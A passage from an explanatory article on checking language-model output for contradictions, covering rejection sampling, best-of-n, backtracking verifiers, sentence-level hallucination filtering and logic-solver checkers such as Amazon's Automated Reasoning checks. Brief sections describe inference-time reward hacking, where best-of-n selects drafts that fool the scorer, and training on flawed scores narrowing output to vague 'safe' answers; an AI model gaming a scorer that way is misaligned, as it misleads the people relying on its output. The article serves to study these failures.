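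In one of those settings, how strict the filter should be depended on the number of attempts. A coding agent with one attempt at each of a set of real software problems solved 32.5% without a filter and 25.1% with a moderately strict one, because the filter rejected some correct solutions and the agent could not try again. A strict filter became worthwhile at four attempts. A missing answer counts as a failure in these figures, which is reasonable for software repair but may not be for a medical text, where no answer is better than a contradictory one.

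### Best-of-n

In best-of-n sampling, the program draws n drafts, the checker scores each one instead of accepting or rejecting it, and the program keeps the draft with the highest score. It always returns a text, even if every draft is poor. Unlike in rejection sampling, the number of draws also affects what kind of draft the program returns, because a larger n favours drafts with extreme scores.

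An extreme score can mean that a draft is excellent or that the checker has badly misjudged it. Suppose 79% of drafts are consistent and score 0.90, and 20% have an obvious contradiction and score 0.40. The last 1% contain a contradiction that confuses the checker, which scores them 0.99. The chance that best-of-n returns a contradictory draft is then:

| n | Contradictory draft chosen |
|---|---|
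| 1 | 21% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 4% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

At first, more drafts help the program avoid the obvious contradictions. Beyond three, extra drafts mainly make the pool more likely to contain one of the rare drafts that the checker misjudges, and the program always picks that draft. Rejection sampling with the same checker and a passing score of 0.5 would return a contradictory text only 1.25% of the time, regardless of the number of draws.

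Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this with the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value the most. They prove that, under common conditions, the true quality of the chosen text keeps rising, keeps falling, or changes direction exactly once as n grows. It can keep rising if the highest-scoring texts really are the best. If there is a peak, a developer can find it by testing different values of n on texts whose true quality is known.

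In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small Llama model write up to 512 answers to each question and a separate model score them. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On a set of hard reasoning questions, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

Their remedy is to penalize unusual text, on which they expect the scorer to be least reliable. They trained a small network on typical answers to predict part of the scorer's internal state. When the prediction is far off, the answer is probably unusual, so the program lowers its score. With this penalty, accuracy at n = 512 was 81.1% on the mathematics questions and 11.0% on the reasoning questions, the latter still well below its peak of 18.5%. In fiction, the penalty could also lower the scores of original stories, since they are unusual too.

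A good scorer can still make best-of-n the better method. In Iyengar's tests on MATH-500, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from many judges was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for accepting or rejecting answers by verdict. On GPQA, the same scorer reached only about 43%, worse than relying on one judge's verdict. As n grows, the accuracy of best-of-n depends only on how accurate the scorer is at the very top of its scale, while that of rejection sampling depends on the scorer's average accuracy over everything it accepts.

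Developers can also combine the two methods by rejecting the drafts that a checker flags and then choosing the remaining draft that scores best on style. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) analyses a similar arrangement for unsafe answers. A bad draft is chosen when the checker misses it and the scorer then ranks it above the others. If the scorer prefers vivid detail, and the most detailed drafts are also the most likely to contain a contradiction that the checker missed, scoring undoes some of the benefit of checking.

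### How filtering favours short, vague and safe text

Even a perfect checker favors drafts that state fewer facts. Suppose half of the drafts state 10 facts and half state 50, and each fact has a 2% risk of contradicting something else in the draft. About 82% of the short drafts are consistent (0.98^10), but only 36% of the long ones (0.98^50). After filtering, short drafts make up 69% of the accepted drafts instead of 50%. A checker that missed 45% of the contradictory drafts would raise the share of short drafts to only 58%, so a better checker makes the imbalance worse.

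Vague drafts have the same advantage. "Ines eventually reached the island" can't conflict with the ferry timetable, but "Ines caught the nine o'clock ferry" can. The perfect checker works correctly in both cases, because the drafts it accepts are the consistent ones the generator writes, but they may not be what the reader wanted.

False alarms also bias the accepted stories toward simple, predictable ones. Suppose a story checker wrongly rejected 49% of complicated plots and 0.6% of simple ones, the rates reported for hard and easy problems in Gupta and Joshi's review. If the generator wrote equal numbers of each, all free of contradictions, complicated plots would make up 34% of the accepted stories.

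Best-of-n can turn a checker's slight bias into an almost absolute one. If half of the drafts are vague and the checker scores vague drafts slightly higher than detailed ones, best-of-10 returns a detailed draft only when all ten are detailed, which happens about once in a thousand times.

The effect can also grow if a developer trains the generator on its own accepted drafts. If each new generator reproduced the mix it was trained on, the 10-fact stories would make up 92% of the accepted drafts after three rounds. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar effect, in which the output of a model trained too hard on a flawed score narrows to "safe" answers of little use.

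A developer can counteract the preference for short text by also rejecting drafts that leave out required facts, but the program then has to generate more drafts. In the example with 10 and 50 facts, it needs an average of 1.7 drafts to get any consistent story and 5.5 to get a consistent story with 50 facts.

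## Checking unfinished text and going back

Rejecting whole drafts takes much more computation as texts get longer. Suppose each paragraph has a 1% chance of introducing a contradiction, independently of the others. A perfect checker then accepts about 13% of 200-paragraph drafts (0.99^200). At 1,000 paragraphs it accepts about 0.004%, so the generator has to write about 23,000 drafts, or 23 million paragraphs, to get one that passes.

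Checking each paragraph as it appears avoids nearly all of this extra writing. If the program discards only the paragraph at fault and tries again, it writes about 1,010 paragraphs to produce a text of 1,000. This works only if the text so far can always be continued with a consistent paragraph.

### Judging a beginning

Suppose a user asks for a story that ends with Ines eating breakfast on the island on Wednesday. The draft opens on Wednesday morning with Ines still on the mainland, and the only way across is a ferry that leaves at noon. The draft is consistent so far, but no consistent continuation can reach the required ending.

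A checker that evaluates only the latest step would miss this problem. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies such checkers, which assume the earlier steps are correct and judge whether the latest one follows from them. In a mathematical example from *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), a program that chose steps by this kind of score kept expanding a formula. Every step was correct, but the program never reached the argument it needed.

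*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses a stronger checker, which accepts a beginning only if at least one ending would make the whole text acceptable. In the paper's simplest example, a generator writes D digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the only acceptable text is all zeros. Generating whole drafts until one is accepted takes 2^D × D digits on average, because only one draft in 2^D is right. Checking after every digit and replacing it if it is rejected takes 2D on average, because each position needs an average of two tries. When D is 20, the first method generates about 21 million digits on average and the second generates 40.

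Checking unfinished text saves work only with a suitable checker, which may be very hard to build. Botta and colleagues prove that for some tasks, checking a finished text is easy but writing an acceptable one is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. One example is picking numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total. A checker that could always tell whether an unfinished answer can still be completed correctly would make this task easy, since a program could try each option in turn and keep one that the checker accepts. Such a checker must therefore be hard to compute too.

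Checking a text's beginning as it is written can change how often each acceptable text appears, even if the checker makes no mistakes. Suppose the generator writes three random digits, each 0 or 1, and any text with at least one 0 is acceptable. If the program rejects only complete drafts, each of the seven acceptable texts appears equally often, about 14% of the time. If it checks after every digit, a draft that starts with 11 survives, and the program then forces the last digit to be 0. The text 110 therefore appears 25% of the time and each of the others 12.5%. In fiction, plots that reach a point with only one acceptable continuation would become too common.

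### An experiment with brackets

Botta and colleagues tested backtracking on strings of 32 round and square brackets, in which every bracket must close in the right order. For example, "[()]" is valid, but "([)]" is not. They trained a small language model on strings with mostly round brackets, then asked it to complete strings with mostly square ones. The prompts supplied 25 to 31 of the 32 characters.

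The checker was a very small network that took the generator's internal state as input. The researchers trained it on fewer than 900 examples, and it classified about 93% of unseen ones correctly. Whenever it flagged the text, the program erased the last few characters, replaced them with the generator's most likely ones, and continued. It could do this only a fixed number of times per string.

Without the checker, the model correctly completed 33% of the beginnings it had previously got wrong. Going back up to four times, by six characters each time, raised this to 92%. When the researchers forced the program to go back once, it completed 37% correctly after erasing one character and 79% after erasing eight. The trouble often began before the last character, in unusual text that the model already handled poorly. Erasing eight characters must also have replaced part of the prompt, which someone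 who wrote the opening of a story might not accept.

The gains were smaller on 10,000 new prompts. Backtracking reduced the number of wrong strings from 240 to 179 with nucleus sampling, which discards unlikely tokens, and from 462 to 200 without nucleus sampling.

Botta and colleagues examined 225 of the remaining mistakes and found that the program had used all its permitted backtracks in every case. Even a perfect checker could not have corrected these mistakes, so they suggest allowing more backtracks. Two details in their results make this suggestion less promising. In the 23 mistakes that the paper prints, the wrong character was always the one the model thought most likely, so random sampling did not cause them. Some backtracks were also responses to false alarms. When the researchers let the model finish flagged beginnings without going back, it completed between 29% and 52% of them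 correctly, depending on the settings, so at least that share had been recoverable.

A second experiment shows the generator's role more clearly. The model CodeLlama had to write eight tests for a simple computer function, and the researchers counted the tests that were both correct and different from one another.

| Method | Correct, distinct tests |
|---|---|
| No checker | 66.0% |
| Random verdicts, up to 4 backtracks | 66.3% |
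| Trained checker, up to 4 backtracks | 71.4% |
| Trained checker, up to 10 backtracks | 69.2% |
| Error-free checker, up to 4 backtracks | 71.9% |
| Error-free checker, up to 10 backtracks | 71.7% |

The gain over no checker is uncertain, since that figure has a standard error of about four points. Replacing the trained checker with an error-free one made almost no difference, and neither did allowing more backtracks. Botta and colleagues suspect that the generator limited the results, because every rewrite gives it another chance to make a mistake. Their program also had no final check, so it returned any text that was still faulty when the backtracks ran out.

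### Small errors over many steps

A checker can estimate the probability that the generator will finish a given beginning acceptably, instead of answering yes or no. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) call this probability the beginning's value in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*. If a program chooses each token in proportion to the generator's probability times the value of the resulting beginning, it produces exactly the same distribution of texts as rejecting whole drafts. In the three-digit example, "11" has a value of one half and "10" has a value of 1, so after a first 1 the program picks "11" a third of the time. All seven acceptable texts are equally likely again.

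Real checkers can only approximate these values, and slight errors build up. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a generator that picks the letters a, b and c at random, where any text without a c is acceptable. If the checker overrates by 10% every beginning that ends in the letter a, the program picks that letter 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. A 100-letter text made up only of a's then becomes about 100 times as likely as it should be. Every text is still acceptable, but the probabilities get further from the correct ones as the texts get longer.

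A late estimate can be worse. In another of their examples, the checker's estimate reflects only the text before the latest token. It can't help choose the next token, so a program that only moves forward writes just as the generator would alone. The estimate does show whether the previous token was a mistake, but the program needs a way to go back and change that token.

### A walk that sometimes goes back

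Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, a method that treats writing as a random walk on a tree where each point is an unfinished or finished text. From any point, the program can add a token or erase the last one. It picks a move at random, in proportion to each move's weight. The weight of adding a token is the generator's probability for it times the checker's estimate for the longer text. The weight of erasing is the checker's estimate for the current text.

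An invented two-sentence story shows how this works. The percentages are the generator's probabilities for each sentence.

```
Start
├── Ines takes the noon ferry (50%)
│   ├── and arrives for breakfast (80%)   contradictory
│   └── and arrives for dinner (20%)      consistent
└── Ines takes her own boat (50%)
    ├── and arrives for breakfast (50%)   consistent
    └── and arrives for dinner (50%)      consistent
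```

The true value of the ferry beginning is 0.2, and that of the boat beginning is 1. Suppose the checker can't tell them apart and rates both 0.6, but judges finished stories perfectly, giving 1 to consistent ones and 0 to the contradictory one. From the ferry sentence, the weight of going back is 0.6, the weight of dinner is 0.2 × 1 and the weight of breakfast is 0.8 × 0. The program therefore goes back three times out of four. Working out the other weights in the same way gives these moves:

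| Current text | Go back | Add breakfast | Add dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon ferry | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Own boat | 37.5% | 31.25% | 31.25% |
| Any finished story | 100% | n/a | n/a |

From the starting point, the program picks the ferry or the boat with equal probability. The full method also stays where it is half the time, which keeps the walk from alternating forever between odd and even lengths. The table and the description of the walk in *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) both omit this.

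The next table compares the finished stories that each method produces.

| Story | Rejecting whole drafts | Moving only forward | Walk, after many steps | Walk, stopped at first finished story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry, dinner | 16.7% | 50% | 16.7% | 28.6% |
| Boat, breakfast | 41.7% | 25% | 41.7% | 35.7% |
| Boat, dinner | 41.7% | 25% | 41.7% | 35.7% |

After many steps, the walk gives the right mix even though the checker overrated the ferry beginning by a factor of three. An estimate that is too high makes the program choose that beginning more often but also go back from it more often, and the two effects cancel. In the long run, the time spent at a finished story is proportional to the generator's probability for the whole story times the final verdict, and does not depend on the estimates along the way. To save time, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped at the first finished story in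 their experiments, which corrects only part of the error.

Only the final check therefore determines which contradictions the walk removes. If it misses the breakfast contradiction, 40% of the finished stories will contain it, the same share as in unchecked drafts. More generally, the walk produces the same share of contradictory texts as rejection sampling with the same final checker, though going back means it needs less computation to find an accepted text.

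### What the guarantee requires

Rohatgi and colleagues prove their main guarantee under two assumptions. The verdict on every finished text must be exact, and the estimate for every beginning must be within a factor of 1 + ε of its true value. The number of steps the walk needs then grows in proportion to

H² × (1 + ε)⁴ × log(1/δ)

apart from smaller factors. H is the length of the text, in tokens or larger blocks, and δ is the permitted difference between the walk's mix of finished texts and the right one. In the ferry example, 1 + ε is 3, which multiplies the bound by 81 but does not change the result the walk settles on. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) found the same pattern after adapting the method to continuous data. Larger checker errors meant more rounds of correction, but the final accuracy was similar.

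The walk may stop partway through a text, so the program may have to run it about H times, or roughly H³ steps in total. For the 1,000-paragraph text, that is a billion steps, more than the 23 million paragraphs that rejecting whole drafts would take. At 2,000 paragraphs, the walk takes about 8 billion steps, while rejecting whole drafts takes about a trillion paragraphs. These figures leave out constant factors, and Rohatgi and colleagues note that a small change to the walk reduces H³ to H².

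The assumption about estimates is also strict. Near the start of the 1,000-paragraph text, the true value is about 0.00004, so an estimate of 0.5 would be too high by a factor of more than 11,000. A beginning with no consistent ending needs an estimate of exactly zero. An ordinary contradiction checker can produce reasonable estimates if we assume a fixed risk of contradiction for each remaining paragraph. If that risk is 1% and the text is consistent so far with 300 paragraphs to go, the estimate is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

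Rohatgi and colleagues used this kind of estimate to write 32-token sentences without the letter "e". A program that only moves forward can block every token with an "e", but it may get stuck with unnatural phrases. After "many of", for example, it cannot write "the". The walk can erase "many of" and start differently. Both methods obeyed the rule, but another language model rated the walk's sentences more coherent over a wide range of settings.

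A second theorem requires the estimates to be accurate only on average and does not need an exact final verdict, but its guarantee is much weaker. With a length of 100 and an average error of 10%, it guarantees that 90% of the right mix, by probability, consists of texts that the walk produces at least 1/58,000 as often as it should. This helps preserve the variety of texts to some extent, but it sets no useful limit on how much of the output is contradictory.

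### Rejecting one sentence at a time

A simpler approach is to check each sentence and never return to accepted ones. *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling* (Li, Channing and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to reduce false statements in long answers. The aim is to stop "snowballing", in which an early error leads to further errors that depend on it. The paper's system, SHARS, can use any detector of false statements.

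The chosen detector measures the model's own uncertainty. It splits a sentence into separate facts, writes questions about each one and has the model answer every question several times. It groups the answers to each question by meaning and calculates their entropy, which is zero if they all agree and higher the more they differ. A fact fails when its average entropy across the questions is above a set threshold.

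SHARS keeps a sentence if all its facts pass, and discards it if none do. If only some pass, the model writes a new sentence from those facts. SHARS lets the model see a discarded sentence while writing the next one, so that it doesn't repeat the same claim. If several sentences in a row fail completely, the answer ends.

A summary of *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling* on the website Paper Notes gives results for the model Qwen3-32B on FactScore, a test in which models write biographies. ChatProtect, the method from ETH Zurich, writes each sentence twice and compares the versions.

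| Method | Questions answered | Supported facts per answer | Unsupported facts per answer | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 99.5% | 9.7 | 8.8 | 52.4% |
| ChatProtect | 98.9% | 6.8 | 8.1 | 54.4% |
| SHARS, set for more information | 92.9% | 11.7 | 4.2 | 73.5% |
| SHARS, set for greater precision | 82.4% | 11.1 | 3.1 | 78.4% |

SHARS roughly halved the number of unsupported facts and increased the number of supported ones. But more than a fifth of the facts were still unsupported even at the stricter setting, and the model left more questions unanswered. The detector accounts for some of the remaining errors. In a separate test, it rated a false fact as more doubtful than a true one only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also cannot catch a false claim that the model repeats every time.

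Rewriting mixed sentences raised the share of questions the model answered from 54% to 92% in one comparison, because without rewriting, a single doubtful fact was enough to discard a whole sentence. The system used roughly 10 to 50 times as much computation as ordinary writing.

These tests measured factual errors, and the summary lists logical inconsistency among the problems that nobody has yet tested SHARS on. The SHARS detector would work poorly for fiction. A model asked for an invented character's birthday would give a different date each time, so the detector would reject the date even if it fitted the story. A filter for stories would need a detector that compares each new sentence with the accepted text, much as *ConWriter* does for each scene.

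Such a filter would require little extra text to be generated, but it would fall far short of removing every contradiction. Suppose it checks each paragraph of the 1,000-paragraph story, misses 45% of contradictions and wrongly rejects 5% of consistent paragraphs. The generator has to write only about 1,060 paragraphs, but the average number of contradictions falls only from ten to nearly five, and fewer than 1% of the stories are entirely consistent. For half the stories to be consistent, the filter could miss only 6.5% of contradictions. For 999 in 1,000 to be consistent, it could miss only about one contradiction in 10,000.

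A filter that never revises accepted text also has to resolve every conflict in favour of the earlier passage. If the first chapter calls Ines "an only child" by mistake and the plot depends on her brother, the filter will reject every scene in which he appears. An editor would fix the mistake by deleting three words, but backtracking would have to erase everything written after it as well.

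## Logic solvers as checkers

A long story needs a checker that misses almost nothing. A logic solver meets that standard, but it works on formulas instead of English, checking whether a set of them can all be true together. To use one on a text, a developer first has to translate each sentence into a formula, usually with a language model.

### Three sentences by hand

Suppose a story about Ines contains these sentences:

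1. Ines crossed to Orsa on Wednesday, either by ferry or in her own boat.
2. The ferry did not sail on Wednesday.
3. Her boat was in the repair yard all that week.

Let F stand for "Ines took the ferry", B for "Ines used her boat", S for "the ferry sailed" and R for "the boat was in the yard". The sentences become "F or B", "not S" and "R". A solver reports that these are consistent, because all three hold when F and R are true and S and B are false. In that case Ines took a ferry that never sailed. A reader knows this is impossible, but no formula connects F with S.

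The translation therefore needs two more rules, "if F then S" and "if R then not B". Sentences 2 and 3 make S false and R true, which leaves four combinations of F and B to try.

| Took the ferry (F) | Used her boat (B) | Formula that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | If F then S; if R then not B |
| Yes | No | If F then S |
| No | Yes | If R then not B |
| No | No | F or B |

Every combination fails, so the text contradicts itself. A critic model that compares the sentences in pairs would miss the contradiction, because any two of them are compatible.

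The same procedure can test whether a statement follows from a text. The program adds the statement's negation to the formulas, and if the result is contradictory, the statement follows from the text. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers can also handle numbers, such as prices and times.

### Where translation goes wrong

The solver's verdict is exact, so a filter built on one can remove every contradiction from a set of formulas. It can remove every contradiction from the text itself only if the translation into formulas captures them all. A missing background rule hides a contradiction, as in the example, and a rule that is too strong creates a false alarm. For instance, "if R then not B" is wrong if the yard let Ines borrow her boat back for a day.

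When a text is vague, the translator has to choose a precise meaning. If it says the noon ferry arrives "in time for breakfast", the translator has to specify the day of arrival in the formula, and that choice determines whether the solver reports a contradiction.

These problems affect even the data for testing translators. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) presents a system that translates instructions into a logic for the order of events, and also reviews existing test collections. The researchers removed 48% of the examples after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies. On the two most strictly filtered collections, the system translated 96.4% and 100% of the sentences correctly. It did less well on driving law, mainly because the formal vocabulary lacked terms for what the law describes.

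Translation errors limit the accuracy of the whole check. *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (2025) describes a system that translates arguments into logic and uses an SMT solver to detect fallacies. Its F1 scores on two collections were 78% and 80%, although the solver made no logical mistakes.

One safeguard is to translate a sentence into logic, back into English and into logic again, then test whether the two formulas are equivalent. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett applied this to Texas transport and wildlife laws in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. A mismatch reveals an error and helps to locate it, but a match is weaker evidence that the translation is correct, since a model can misread a sentence the same way twice.

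### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, sells a checker of this kind. A company uploads a document of rules, such as a refund policy, and the service checks a chatbot's answers against it. AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in its launch announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025).

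Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) described the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, and a later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives detailed results. A language model first translates the document into variables and rules, one passage at a time, and the system merges variables that have the same meaning. When the chatbot answers a question, other language models translate the question and answer into a premise and a conclusion. The solver then gives one of four main verdicts:

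- Impossible: the premise contradicts the rules.
- Invalid: the conclusion contradicts the rules.
- Valid: the conclusion follows from the rules and the premise.
- Satisfiable: the conclusion could be true or false, depending on facts that nobody has stated.

The solver tests for "impossible" first because, in standard logic, contradictory premises imply every conclusion. Without this test, a customer who asked a self-contradictory question could get any answer approved.

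An and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented park. Admission costs $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and there is a 10% tax. Visitors can pay up to half the fee with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value, but using credits caps the discount at 25%. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and the chatbot's answer is no.

Without credits, the senior pays $22.50 plus $10 plus tax, or $35.75, which is 35 cents too much. With credits, the fee rises to $38.125, but the credits cover $15 of it and cost only $9. The senior then pays $32.125 plus tax, or $35.34, and can get in. The solver found this case and returned "satisfiable". Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both approved the chatbot's answer on the assumption that a smaller discount must mean a higher total.

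Even in this example, the result depends on how the translator interprets a phrase. The policy applies the tax to "the final expense", which the system translates as the money the visitor spends. If the phrase meant the full fee of $38.125, the route with credits would cost $35.94, and the chatbot would have been right to say no.

### What the 99% figure measures

The main test used questions about 59 policy documents. An and colleagues started with answers that people had labelled, then made wrong versions by removing conditions, reversing claims or merging incompatible ones. This gave 377 valid answers and 186 that the checker should not approve. They ran each answer through the checker three times, for 1,689 decisions in total.

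The system wrongly approved an answer in 10 of those decisions. The paper defines soundness as the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, which gives 99.4%. A checker that refused every answer would score 100%, and one that approved every answer would score 67%.

However, the system approved only 169 of the 1,131 valid cases and refused the other 85%. Of the 179 answers it approved, 10 (5.6%) were wrong. Its accuracy, meaning the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. The next table compares it with other checkers in the same test.

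| Checker | Wrong answers approved | Valid answers approved | Wrong share of approved answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations must agree | 1.8% | 14.9% | 5.6% |
| Amazon, two of three must agree | 2.5% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| Amazon, single translation | 4.8% | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| LINC, an earlier logic system | 0.2% | 6.6% | 1.3% |
| Language model, three verdicts must agree | 5.4% | 32.4% | 7.6% |
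| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 8.8% | 55.0% | 7.3% |

An answer approved by Amazon's system was only slightly more likely to be right than one approved by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Sonnet approved almost four times as many valid answers. The main advantage of Amazon's system is that it approves few wrong answers in total. An and colleagues chose to measure the total because their customers want to know how often a chatbot's user will receive a wrong answer marked as valid.

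If the chatbot were right 90% of the time and the error rates stayed the same, only 1.3% of approved answers would be wrong, but the system would approve fewer than 14% of all answers. The rest would go back for revision or to a human.

### Comparing several translations

Three language models translate each answer separately to guard against translation errors. The solver then compares their formulas by meaning, so "the fee is not above $50" and "the fee is at most $50" count as the same. The confidence score for a claim is the share of translations that imply it, and by default all three must imply it.

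This reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut approved valid answers from 317 to 169. It cannot catch a phrase that all three models misread in the same way. Checking takes 5 to 15 seconds per answer on average.

Human review of the rules did more to reduce refusals. An and colleagues tested the system on 62 example answers about the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. Before the review, it approved 11 of the 44 valid answers and 2 of the 18 wrong ones. After people spent several hours revising the rules, it approved 20 valid answers and no wrong ones. However, the reviewers had already seen about two thirds of the examples, and with only 18 wrong answers tested, the true rate of approving wrong answers could still be as high as about 15%.

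One of the corrected problems involved exceptions in the airline's refund policy. The policy first states that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, then lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline refused to board. Readers understand that the exceptions override the general rule. The automatic translation introduced a contradiction that was not in the policy by turning both into rules without exceptions, so the solver returned "impossible" for a passenger who had been denied boarding.

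### What a valid answer leaves unchecked

The solver checks only what its variables describe. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims a right to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the rules have no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may return "valid". The service also only reports its findings, so a customer who wants a filter has to program the rule for acting on them.

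A language model can use the reports to revise rejected answers. In a test with customer policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers that the system marked valid from 9% to 46%. Repeated attempts can also produce a bad answer that the checker approves, as with rejection sampling, so An and colleagues included 14 questions that the source documents do not answer. After up to ten rounds of revision, Amazon's system approved an answer to one of them. A checker that combined three language-model verdicts approved answers to nine, and three other language-model checkers approved answers to all 14. Repeated attempts are therefore much less likely to get a bad answer past a solver, which may matter more in practice than the small difference in the table.

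All these results come from Amazon's own staff, who used a modified set of questions that they have not released. They note that mechanically altered answers may not resemble the mistakes a chatbot makes on its own.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), working outside Amazon, found a similar imbalance in *VerifierBench*, where they asked 19 language models to write programs that check whether a software agent has completed a task. The programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. In the records they analysed, at least 88% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to a task. One such program, written by GPT-6 Astra, rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted tools left out a harmless lookup. A developer could catch many such faults by first confirming that a checker accepts at least one valid solution.

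### Limits of the solver itself

Even with a perfect translation, checking consistency can take too long. A text with 300 true-or-false statements has 2^300 possible combinations of true and false, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that deciding whether any combination makes a set of logical formulas true is NP-complete. A program can quickly confirm that a given combination works, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Practical cases are often easier because most sentences involve only a few facts and settling one fact settles others, which lets the solver rule out huge numbers of combinations at once.

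First-order logic, which adds "every" and "some", is even harder to check. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide correctly, for every set of first-order formulas, whether the set is consistent. A systematic search for a proof will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but the search may never end if there isn't.

For example, suppose every islander has a taller neighbour, nobody is taller than themselves, and "taller" carries over (if Ana is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cem, then Ana is taller than Cem). These statements can all be true only if the island has infinitely many people. A program that tries islands with one, two, three and more people will never find one that fits, but it will never find a contradiction either. A person can spot the pattern, and so can a program designed for it, but no program can handle all such cases.

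A developer can avoid the problem by limiting the story to a fixed cast. With 20 characters, "everyone knows everyone else" becomes 380 plain statements about pairs, and the solver will always finish, given enough time. Amazon's system also leaves out "every" and "some", because policies written for ordinary readers rarely need them in complicated combinations. But it lets rules multiply unknown numbers together, which for whole numbers makes the problem undecidable again. AWS warns that such rules may cause the check to time out or return "too complex". If a filter rejects whatever the solver can't approve, a timeout can cause a false alarm but not a missed contradiction.

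### Repairing a set of answers

A solver can also choose which statements to change, but making them consistent does not necessarily make them true. Suppose a model answers no when asked whether film A came out after film B, and no again when asked whether B came out after A. If the films came out on different dates, exactly one answer is right. Changing either answer makes the pair consistent, but leaves both right or both wrong. The repair raises the expected share of right answers only if it changes the wrong answer more than half the time.

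Early systems used a model's other answers to make that choice. *BeliefBank* (2021) gave a question-answering model a memory of its earlier answers. An early draft, *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021), describes two ways to use the memory. A solver reversed answers that clashed strongly with the others, and the program sent some questions to the model again with related answers as context. The solver needed logical rules that the researchers had collected in advance.

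Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, replaced those rules with a classifier that estimates how any two answers are related. One model they tested generated the claims that a sparrow is a bird and that birds have feet, but also that a sparrow does not have feet. Their system, ConCoRD, assigns a weight to every combination of answers and picks the one with the highest weight. Each statement accepted as true multiplies the weight by p / (1 − p), where p is the model's probability that the statement is true. Each broken relation multiplies the weight by one minus the classifier's confidence in that relation.

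Suppose the model assigns a probability of 95% to "a sparrow is a bird" and 40% to "a sparrow has feet", and the classifier assigns a probability of 90% that the first implies the second. The model's original answers, that a sparrow is a bird but has no feet, have a weight of 19 × 0.1, or 1.9. The answers that a sparrow is a bird and has feet have a weight of 19 × 0.67, or about 12.7, so ConCoRD corrects the mistaken answer about feet.

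The same calculation can spread an error. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to "a whale is a fish" and 30% to "a whale has gills", and the classifier assigns 95% probability to fish having gills. The heaviest combination is then that a whale is a fish and has gills, so the solver changes the model's correct answer about gills to agree with its mistake about fish.

In tests on simple facts about animals, plants and similar things, the sound corrections outweighed such cases. With the smaller of two question-answering models, ConCoRD raised the F1 score from 83.1% to 91.4%, and the share of applicable logical rules that the answers obeyed from 83.5% to 92.0%. When the researchers gave the solver the correct rules instead of the classifier's estimates, the share of rules obeyed rose further, to 93.4%, but the F1 score fell to 86.2%.

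### Repairing forecasts

Forecasts can contradict each other by degrees. If a model gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%, the total is 110%, and a trader could bet against the two forecasts and profit whatever happened. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use this guaranteed profit as a measure of inconsistency. For a forecast p and a forecast q of the opposite, it is

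−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This is zero when p and q add up to one, and about 0.01 in the example. The calculation also gives the consistent prices that the trader would set, about 45% for the event and 55% for its opposite.

The repair system ArbitrageForecaster generates related questions, prompts the model for forecasts, and returns a corrected forecast for the original question. Its answers can still conflict because it corrects each forecast against a different set of related questions. Suppose the model gives a question 50%, its paraphrase 60%, and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 70%. The system averages the first pair to about 55% and the second pair to about 65%, so the corrected forecasts for the question and its paraphrase still disagree.

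Repeating the repair reduces such gaps but quickly becomes expensive. Using all ten of the paper's consistency rules takes 49 model calls per question, and r rounds take 49^r. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, one round costs about 2 cents per question and four rounds about $2,500. Paleka and colleagues therefore tested only three of the rules. Two require the answer to a question to be consistent with the answers to its negation and its paraphrase. The third, called expected evidence, links the probability of one event to that of another. If a storm has a 25% chance, and a ferry has an 80% chance of being cancelled in a storm and 4% otherwise, the ferry's overall chance of cancellation must be 23%.

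The table gives the average inconsistency on each repaired rule before and after four rounds, and the average over all ten rules after those rounds. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 or 0. Lower is better for every figure. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25.

| Repair | Repaired rule | All ten rules | Brier score |
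|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 0.030 | 0.185 |
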